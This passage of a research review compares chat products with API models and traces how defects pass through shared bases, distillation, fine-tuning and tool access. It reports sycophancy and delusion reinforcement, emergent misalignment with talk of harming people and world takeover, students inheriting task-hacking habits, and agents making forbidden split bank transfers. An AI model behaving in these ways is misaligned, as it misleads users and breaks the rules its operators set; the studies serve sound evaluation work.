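| AA-Omniscience (expert facts) | 49.9 | 46.0 | 0.96 |
| AITA (share of pairs without sycophancy) | 79.1 | 67.2 | 0.50 |

Sycophancy, measured by the AITA benchmark, accounts for a good part of the overall gap between chat and API. The gap on the other eight benchmarks averages about 2.4 points. The largest single difference was also on AITA, where Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both parties in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in chat.

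Wang and colleagues argue that moving from the API to the chat product can lower accuracy as much as going back a model version. The absolute difference in API scores between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off averaged 4.5 points. GPT 5.4 Thinking's gap between API and chat averaged 5.0 points with each benchmark weighted equally. But that comparison depends on WinoGrande, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in chat. Without WinoGrande, the gap falls to 3.3 points and the version difference to 4.0.

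The chat products were also less repeatable. When the team asked the same question twice through the API, the two answers were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in chat. ChatGPT had the largest differences, 5.6 points with GPT 5.4 Thinking and 3.9 with GPT 5.3 Instant, while no Claude or Gemini system differed by more than 1.6. Low repeatability makes user complaints harder to interpret, because a question that fails for one person may work for another.

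The rank correlation averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. When scores are this close, a gap of two or three points or ordinary variation between runs is enough to reorder the systems. With only seven systems, each correlation is a rough estimate.

Systems can rank differently in chat and through the API even when their scores are widely spread. AITA scores were well spread out, but the gap between chat and API scores varied so much from system to system that the correlation between the two was only 0.50. GPT 5.3 Instant was the most sycophantic of the seven systems through the API but the third least sycophantic in chat.

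### Adding the chat product's instructions

A plain API call lacks the system prompt that the provider uses in its chat product, so the prompt was a likely cause of the chat products' lower consistency. Wang and colleagues added approximate, publicly circulating versions of these prompts, which may be incomplete or out of date, to the API calls for five of the systems. This reproduced most of the difference. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat products' 94.8%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

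They did not close the accuracy gap. The team reports that its average size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The scores in their results table give smaller averages, about 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, but also show no improvement.

Some individual scores changed much more than these averages. With the added prompt, GPT 5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score dropped from 88% to 63%, although the chat product scored 91%. Gemini 3 Flash in fast mode sided with both parties in 14% of AITA pairs without the prompt and 44% with it, compared with 33% for the chat product. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 21% to 12%, further from its chat product's 32%. A system prompt can clearly change a model's behaviour a great deal, but these prompts were not enough to make the API models match the chat products.

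Other settings explained even less. Changing the temperature or a related randomness setting made no detectable difference to accuracy on the two benchmarks the team tried. Changing how much the model reasoned made a significant difference in one of eight comparisons.

### Two audits that disagree about sycophancy

Klem and Peters ran a much larger test of sycophancy, with 57,000 responses from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For 1,000 posts whose authors the Reddit forum had judged to be at fault, they checked whether the model validated the author, softened its criticism or accepted the author's framing. They also used 1,000 of the paired posts.

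Sycophancy was more common in chat for three of the four models. Pooled over all measures, the rates were 82% in chat and 64% through the API for ChatGPT, 64% and 45% for Claude, and 57% and 47% for Gemini. DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API overall, mainly because of the paired posts. It sided with both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43.0% in chat, the largest difference in the study. Klem and Peters suggest that cultural differences in how companies develop models may contribute, but they did not test this.

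Randomness is unlikely to explain these results. Setting the API temperature to zero changed none of the 12 conclusions that could be rechecked. When every prompt was run three times in the chat products, 15 of 16 conclusions were the same in each round.

The two audits got different results for GPT-5.3. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT sided with both parties 24 percentage points more often in chat than through the API. Wang and colleagues, using 100 pairs from the same collection rather than 1,000, found that it did so 3 points less often in chat, a difference that could be due to chance. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap between the audits. They used different accounts, and OpenAI may have changed the product or the API alias between them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, both teams found more sycophancy in chat.

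### Delusions over twenty turns

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in longer conversations than benchmarks and forum posts, which take one question and one answer. Each conversation began with one of 14 messages about conspiracies, early signs of mania, pseudoscience and similar subjects. Another model, Kimi K2, then played an impressionable user for 20 turns. Testing both models through the chat interface and the API produced 56 conversations.

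Two research assistants graded each reply. They flagged four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). Each flag had a strength from 1 to 3, and one reply could earn several. The average totals per turn were:

| Model | Harmful, API | Harmful, chat | Protective, API | Protective, chat |
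|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API, where it almost never suggested outside help, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse in chat. The evidence for a difference is much stronger for ChatGPT-4o, whose harmful scores differ by 5.3 (standard errors of about 1.5 and 1.3). ChatGPT-5's differ by only 0.3 (standard errors of 0.65 and 0.42) and could easily be equal.

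Most of ChatGPT-4o's gap came from delusion reinforcement, which scored 6.6 through the API and 3.6 in chat. Sycophancy differed little, at 1.98 and 1.66. The gaps in delusion reinforcement and escalation were widest at the start and had closed after about 15 turns, so a short test would have overstated the difference in long conversations.

The grading was fairly noisy. The two assistants' scores for individual behaviours correlated at 0.41 overall, and at only 0.09 for harmful advice. Kirgis and colleagues report that their main results hold whether they use either assistant's grades or GPT-5's. ChatGPT-4o was also clearly worse than ChatGPT-5, by a factor of three in chat and six through the API.

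### When one side changes

The chat product and the API can change independently, so a paired audit may soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues compared API results for the same 14 openers from mid-August and early October 2025. In August, the endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In October, protective behaviour was ahead by a roughly similar ratio.

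Only GPT-5 graded that comparison, so it lacks the human check behind the other results. But ChatGPT-4o's endpoint gave roughly the same results both times, which suggests that the test had not changed much. OpenAI probably pointed the GPT-5 endpoint at a newer snapshot. The endpoint's name is an alias, which OpenAI describes as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses. An organisation using a pinned version would not have had this reversal. For one using the alias, a complaint from August would have been a poor guide to behaviour in October, even though the model name was the same.

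Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, recorded a change that affected only the chat interface. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility, from 0 to 100, of an ethnonationalist claim that presents migration as a form of genetic erosion. Around the start of November 2025, Grok 4's web version gave scores from 10 to 92. Within two weeks, its scores had settled between 70 and 75, while the API average stayed at 24.8. The team found no official documentation of a change.

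Grok 4.1 Fast later diverged in the opposite direction, scoring lower on the web than through the API. In late November it averaged about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. By February 2026 the API average was still 75, but 13 of 15 web runs returned a zero with no explanation. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros were a malfunction rather than a considered rejection of the claim, because slower versions of Grok on the same site gave moderate scores with reasons. All the models rated an accepted evolutionary claim near 100 and a refuted one near 0, so the differences were specific to the disputed claim.

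The comparison covered only one such claim, with few web runs, but the web and API versions of a model sometimes differed in every run. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a score in all 15 web runs and gave a score of 25 in all 20 API runs. The web versions did not consistently give the claim more or less credence than the API versions did. GPT-4.1 scored it 35 through the API and 13 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored it 15 through the API and 36 on the web.

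### Responses to an injured user

*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares how Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok respond to a distressed user who may be in danger. The team wrote one message of about 120 words in which the user describes confronting someone for using their perfume without permission. The argument became physical, and the user fell down some stairs and now has a bump on the forehead. The team gave each model this message as speech through an API, as speech in the chat product and as text in the chat product. They collected 30 responses for each of the 12 combinations of model and condition and coded what each response did.

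| Model | Asks about safety: API | Asks about safety: voice chat | Asks about safety: text chat | Advises medical care: API | Advises medical care: voice chat | Advises medical care: text chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 22 | 23 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Gemini | 0 | 8 | 28 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT | 0 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Grok | 0 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

No model asked about the user's safety or condition in any of the 120 API responses. One Gemini response did address safety by telling the user to contact emergency services if they were in immediate danger, but this did not count because it wasn't a question. Every API and text chat response included medical advice, but fewer voice chat responses did. Shorter answers do not fully explain that drop, because GPT's voice and text answers were about the same length.

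The design cannot show what caused any of the differences between the API and the chat products, because the models or inputs also differed. The API tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gpt-audio-1.5 and a dedicated Grok voice model, while the chat tests used Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT 5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5. Claude was Sonnet 5 in both, but Anthropic's API does not accept audio, so the researchers sent a transcript with measurements of pitch, pauses and loudness. That may have made the message look more like a file to analyse than a person asking for help.

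The study also had two smaller problems. The team collected GPT's chat responses through a task-oriented version of ChatGPT rather than the ordinary chat, and a length limit cut off eight of GPT's 30 API responses, possibly before a closing question about safety. The finding still matters to anyone who builds on an API, because all four API models left out a question that at least some of the chat products often asked. But it comes from testing one message, and Lee and colleagues warn against using their figures to infer how the models behave in other scenarios.

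### Refusals and medical content

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that chat products are more cautious than APIs. In October 2025, they sent 100 statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, crime and similar subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the chat interface and the API. They then asked human and AI judges which answer showed more moderation, such as warnings or withheld information.

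All three comparative judges picked the chat answer as the more moderated one more often than the API answer, but the size of the difference depended mostly on the judge. For ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the chat answer for 78 statements and the API answer for 5. GPT-4o's counts were 18 and 13. The two human annotators, working together, counted only 3 and 1 for ChatGPT, and 6 and 4 for Gemini. The annotators' difference of two statements in a hundred is very weak evidence of a separate policy for chat.

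The team also used a classifier that labelled each answer separately. It marked 86% of ChatGPT's answers as moderated in chat and 26% through the API. For Gemini, it marked 78% in chat and 89% through the API, the opposite of the paper's main conclusion. Lipphardt and colleagues describe chat as consistently more restrictive, but their data support at most a tendency for these two models.

Medical answers are closer to the hospital's concerns. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through ChatGPT and the API, three times each. With GPT-5.3, 98% of chat answers invited the patient to continue, by asking for details or offering more help, compared with 71% through the API. With GPT-5.4 the pattern reversed, to 67% in chat and 99% through the API. A deployer who measured the difference on GPT-5.3 and corrected for it would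 have predicted GPT-5.4's behavior less accurately than one who made no correction.

The medical content was more stable. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts that each answer added to the patient's question. With GPT-5.3, a chat answer and an API answer shared about 62% of their combined concepts, while two answers from the same route shared 65%. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 59% and 62%. Switching between chat and the API made only slightly more difference than asking again through the same route. These percentages don't measure whether the advice was correct.

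### From an API call to an integrated deployment

None of these teams could confirm that the chat interface and the API ran the same model snapshot. Providers publish matching names but do not let outsiders inspect the weights, which Wang and colleagues name as a central limitation of their work. Outsiders cannot see the serving stack either. A measured gap therefore reflects the combined effect of all differences between the two systems, including any in the weights.

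The hospital would need to separate these causes. If ChatGPT agrees too readily because of its system prompt, the hospital may avoid the problem by writing its own prompt. If the cause is different post-training in the chat snapshot, the hospital may avoid the problem by using an ordinary API model, but could inherit it by choosing a chat alias. Kirgis and colleagues point out that most enterprise customers don't use the chat endpoints they tested. None of the audits included the hospital's GPT-4o snapshot, from August 2024.

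An API call also differs from a finished deployment. Most of the audits sent each prompt without the instructions and patient records that the hospital's software adds. In the experiment with added prompts, instructions alone changed one model's score by far more than the gap between the API and the chat product. Even if an audit finds that a chat product and an API model behave alike, the hospital's configuration could behave quite differently from both.

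Large differences between models are the most likely to hold in another setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last on expert facts through both routes, with 14% and 12%, and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking came first, with 63% and 62%. ChatGPT-4o also reinforced delusions far more than ChatGPT-5 through both routes. An organisation could reasonably use results like these to decide which models to test first, but a lead of a point or two in someone else's setting is not enough reason to choose one model over another.

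The existence of a defect also carried over between the API and chat more reliably than its rate. All seven systems in the benchmark audit sided with both parties in some of the AITA pairs in both settings, but the rates ranged from 13% to 32% through the API and from 21% to 56% in chat. ChatGPT's rate for the dose mistake therefore would not predict the hospital's rate, even with a standard correction.

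It is especially unsafe to assume that protective behaviour seen in a chat interface will carry over to an API. If a clinic builds a messaging service on an API because it has seen ChatGPT ask injured people whether they are safe, it should instruct the model to ask that question and then count how often it does.

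## Experiments on models that share a base

Paired audits can show that a chat product and an API model behave differently, but not which stage of training caused the difference. Researchers can investigate this directly with open models by training one base model in several ways and checking which defects all the resulting versions share. A defect that comes from the base should appear in every product built on it, including a chatbot and a hospital's records software, while one that comes from later training should appear only in the versions that had that training.

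### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran this kind of experiment on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they ask the model to choose an allocation level for some purpose. In a second version, they first ask whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. An anchored model gives higher answers to the second version. The bias score is the average difference between the two sets of answers, scaled to run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no systematic bias. They measured 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each.

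The researchers needed base models whose makers had published the fine-tuning data, and chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's original fine-tuning used Tulu-2, a curated set of dialogues. T5's used Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers trained each base on its own dataset and on the other's, a method they call cross-tuning. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, to produce 12 models. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

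The results varied somewhat with the seed, and a bias could be near zero with one seed and much larger with another. Averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so repeating roughly the same fine-tuning only partly reproduced the pattern of biases.

To compare the influence of the base and the data, the team treated each model's scores as a point in space and grouped the points in four ways. The silhouette score in the table is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated, and near 0 when they overlap.

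| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By an algorithm that looks for two clusters | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping by base model worked better than grouping by fine-tuning data, and at least about as well as the algorithm's own clusters. But 0.104 is a low score. Models with different bases were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same base, so two versions of one base can still have quite different biases.

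Some biases kept their direction when the fine-tuning data changed. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the original fine-tuned OLMo scored -0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. After cross-tuning, most OLMo-based models stayed negative and most T5-based models stayed positive. Before any fine-tuning, the two bases had scored 0.04 and -0.03. The bases passed on a tendency to develop the bias in one direction, which testing the base models alone would not have revealed.

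Itzhak and colleagues checked the result on versions of Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. These models also grouped by base, so the main result probably did not come from the shortcut of training only added weights.

All four bases are small and old by current standards, with 7 to 11 billion parameters and release dates no later than 2024. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment cannot show that their pretraining data caused the difference in results. The fine-tuning used general instruction data, without the reinforcement learning used for current chatbots. More extensive post-training might override more of what the base contributes.

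### One base, different weak points

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied newer models with longer post-training, and their results show limits to what a shared base can predict. They tested 741 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from 30 open model lineages. In each trial, the model reads a short first-person story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Huang and Cai measure sycophancy as how much more likely the model is to abandon the first verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

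In most lineages, this tendency was present before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra chance of abandoning a verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after its developers added instruction data late in pretraining. Post-training then raised or lowered the overall amount, typically by about 11 points. To that extent, the base model predicts whether models built on it will be sycophantic.

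A shared base is much less useful for predicting which questions will expose the problem. In the peanut story, the chance that Hermes-3 would abandon its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when a user disagreed. For Meta's chat model, built from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

Huang and Cai used other checkpoints to predict how each finished model would react to 240 such stories, after accounting for how each checkpoint answered without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, using the checkpoint after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. Using a sibling, a model built from the same base with different post-training, removed 19%. Using the base removed at most 15% for any of the six finished models in this comparison.

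An auditor looking for the 20% of stories that most affected Tülu-3 70B would find 90% of them by testing that model's own earlier checkpoint. Testing a sibling would find only 50%, which is still useful because choosing stories at random would find 20%.

This is compatible with the cross-tuning result, because models can have similar overall biases and still differ greatly on particular questions. That matters for the hospital because a user complaint is about a particular question. If ChatGPT's GPT-4o and the hospital's snapshot had the same base but different post-training, the hospital should expect its model to accept some wrong doses, but perhaps not the dose in the complaint. Pasting the user's exact question into the hospital's system is therefore a poor test, and many varied notes would be better. Huang and Cai's evidence comes from one-word verdicts on English test items, and models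 may behave differently on longer medical texts.

The kind of post-training also matters. For five versions of OLMo-3 7B that had only reinforcement learning after pretraining, the base predicted between 33% and 94% of the pattern. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports a similar result for problem solving. When different groups applied reinforcement learning to the same starting model, it mostly improved on the same rarely solved problems, while a second starting model improved on largely different ones. But reinforcement learning does not always preserve the base's pattern. In OLMo-2 32B, it produced most of the final pattern of sycophancy.

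Of a base model's defects, missing skills are probably the most likely to pass to all its versions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that a short post-training stage cannot add basic retrieval and reasoning skills that pretraining left out, because full fine-tuning fails unless it lasts about as long as pretraining did. In the paper's 8-billion-parameter models, even the simplest two-step reasoning began to appear only after a trillion tokens of training text. If a chatbot cannot combine facts from two documents because its base never learned to, a different system prompt or a little fine-tuning is unlikely to fix the same weakness in other products built on that base.

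Other defects appear after pretraining in many model families. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training made models match human behaviour less closely across families, sizes and training methods, and that the decline was larger in newer models. Researchers who use models to simulate people should therefore expect the problem in most chat models, whatever the base.

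### Unrelated models that share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Including correct answers would inflate the rate, because any two good models agree on most questions.

On HELM, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models on 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and questions that usually had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

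Sharing a company or an architecture explained part of this agreement. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. Architecture is only a rough stand-in for a shared base, because two models can have the same architecture but be pretrained separately. On HELM, the company effect was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Based on the regression's combined estimates, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

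Some pairs of models share errors much more often than average. Two Llama models, one of which is apparently a version of the other with vision added, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A buyer who picks a second supplier to avoid the first one's errors could unknowingly get nearly the same model.

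Later work has questioned how much of the agreement comes from the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can seem to fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. When the analysis accounted for difficulty, the excess correlation on the same two leaderboards shrank greatly or reversed. This weakens the claim that the models are alike, but a deployer's model will probably still get questions wrong if they are hard for every model.

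Models also share wrong answers in professional subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

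Three 2026 studies compared related and unrelated models, and found that the relationship made little difference:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading judges from different providers and at 0.40 among Gemini judges. Between leading and open-weight judges the correlation was only 0.07, so similar ability may matter more than a shared maker.
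- In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models graded Korean customer-support conversations. Two models from one provider agreed about as much as two from different providers.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities. They tended to err in the same direction on the same items, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike.

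Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why family makes so little difference. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The team tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The error correlation averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If two models each accepted 10% of false claims, these correlations imply that both would accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time within a family and 3.3% across families, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The measured rates of shared error also differed by 0.9 percentage points, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them.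 With a second type of classifier, the rate was lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).

Unrelated models often make the same mistake, and models that share a base often don't, so the hospital could also run its dose test on models from other companies. If those models repeat the wrong doses too, the problem is common and changing supplier may not help. If only the hospital's model repeats them, a different model might solve the problem.

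Tieman and Markou (2026) suggest in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that how similarly two models write may be a better guide to their shared errors than who made them. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much one model's answers helped a file-compression program shorten another's. Pairs with less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for ability and meaning. The average correlation was a modest -0.22, and the relationship was weaker when they used better measures of meaning. They suspect that models have grown alike because developers use similar data and methods, and possibly because some models learn from others' output.

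### Traits that pass through distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper models from large ones. It is a second way that defects can pass from a flagship model to smaller models in its family, even when the defects are not visible in the training text.

In a 2025 experiment summarised in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), Cloud and colleagues gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a preference for owls. The teacher then generated data with no connection to owls, such as sequences of numbers. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too. They called this effect subliminal learning, and did not see it when the teacher and student came from different starting models.

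The explanation is that teacher and student begin with the same weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, even when the data has nothing to do with owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the link between a preference and particular numbers is more or less random, so only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from the numbers. The signal also seems to be concentrated in the few positions where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. Masking those positions removes most of the transfer, according to a summary of earlier work in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

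*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that harmful habits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a liking for owls. Students trained only on a teacher's numbers tried to hack their way through a task in 58.3% of attempts. In all the paper's experiments, the trait was weaker in the students than in their teachers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting point, but can occur without one. They fine-tuned small open models to favour an animal, trained students on numbers those models generated, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than any control did, and the typical rise in the animal's probability among those students.

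| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Here, "starting weights" means the random values a network has before pretraining, so two models can share them and still become different base models, as in the second row.

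The advantage of a shared base was much less clear when students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of finished text. Preferences then passed between models with different bases in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from a model with a different base than from one that shared its base. These results come from small models without chat training and mostly concern preferences about animals, so they show that such transfer is possible but don't establish how often it happens in commercial distillation.

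Ordinary distillation, where the training text can show the trait openly, passes on defects unevenly. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) found that students that process images and text inherited their teachers' biases and failure modes, and *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) traced some students' invented facts to overconfident teachers. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models gave toxic answers to ordinary prompts 20.3% of the time, against 17.7% for standard instruction-tuned models, and stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, against 4.9%. So a complaint about a flagship is a good reason to test a smaller model distilled from it, but does not show that the smaller model has the defect. Checking the distillation data for bad examples is not enough to rule out the defect.

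Deployers may not know which models are related. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that on platforms for sharing open models, developers report a model's parent voluntarily and nobody verifies it. Ancestry also matters for security, because weaknesses found in one model transfer better to models fine-tuned from it than to unrelated ones.

### Defects that fine-tuning adds

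Fine-tuning can also create defects that the original model didn't have. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. When asked about other subjects, the model produced text about harming people and taking over the world, though the training data contained nothing like this.

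Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot the hospital uses. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, that do not invite a harmful answer. They also trained a second copy on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety somewhat. Training on insecure code raised misalignment by 13 percentage points on these sentences and by 23 points on a test of deception. People using GPT-4o in ChatGPT could not have found this defect, because it did not exist until someone fine-tuned the model.

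The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Betley and colleagues' headline rate of about 20% came from eight questions they had selected as interesting, and the rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models twice each. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Three did so once, and the other seven never did. Larger models and models that were better aligned to begin with were more susceptible.

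*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. Differences in training data may explain much of this disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training Qwen3-32B on insecure code produced no misalignment, but training it on medical data produced misalignment in about 42% of answers.

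Training settings also matter. Models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. OpenAI's service didn't provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained it with much smaller steps, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss of skill at the task. Two customers could therefore fine-tune the same snapshot on the same data with different settings and get models with different defects.

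The original model still has some influence on the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict which test questions would bring out misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important locations inside the network were the same in every fine-tuned version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning strengthens something already present from pretraining, and cites a study in which all four of the pretraining datasets tested left models susceptible. Others attribute the effect to the intentions that the training examples imply, or to the training process itself. If the pretraining explanation is right, the original model supplies the potential for the defect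 and fine-tuning makes it appear, much as with the biases in the cross-tuning experiment.

Even the harmless examples a hospital might use for fine-tuning can make a model less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with the models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The result for MedGemma depended on the model's size.

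If the hospital had fine-tuned its snapshot on its own discharge summaries, it could run the same test notes through the original and the fine-tuned version. Mistakes that appear only in the fine-tuned version probably come from the hospital's own training, and complaints about ChatGPT would not have revealed them. On OpenAI's platform, the hospital would have to make this comparison before 14 January 2027, when both versions shut down.

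## Experiments that move a model from conversation to tool use

Fine-tuning can give two copies of GPT-4o different defects, but even an unchanged copy may behave differently once it has tools. Many integrated deployments provide them. The hospital, for example, might let its model update patients' medication lists as well as draft summaries. If ChatGPT users find that GPT-4o refuses improper requests, the hospital still needs to know whether the model will refuse them when it could carry them out. Researchers have studied this by giving a model tools without changing its weights.

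### A bank transfer with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley built a simulated bank for *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026). The bank's rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B requests such as moving $2,000 to correct an internal error. In one condition, the model could only reply in text. In the second, it could also make transfers, but the simulator blocked forbidden ones. In the third, the simulator recorded forbidden transfers and let them through. This design let the team distinguish what a model said from the transfers it attempted and those it completed.

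Each model received five kinds of request, 50 of each per condition, for 1,500 runs in total. The table gives the share of runs with a violation. In text, a violation is advice that breaks the rules, and with tools it is an attempted or completed transfer that breaks them.

| Kind of request | Llama, text (%) | Llama, tools (%) | Mistral, text (%) | Mistral, tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
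| Described as an internal adjustment | 0 | 85 | 0 | 76 |
| Needs arithmetic first | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Claims special authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Describes an emergency | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

Llama complied every time in text, but this did not indicate how it would behave with tools. Mistral sometimes failed to comply in text, although the paper's abstract describes both models as fully compliant there.

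A model without tools cannot make a transfer and may decline for that reason alone, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore does not count a reply as a refusal if it only mentions missing tools. In the example that Yu and colleagues print, an unnamed model cited the $1,000 limit in its text reply, so it had apparently understood the rule that it broke with tools.

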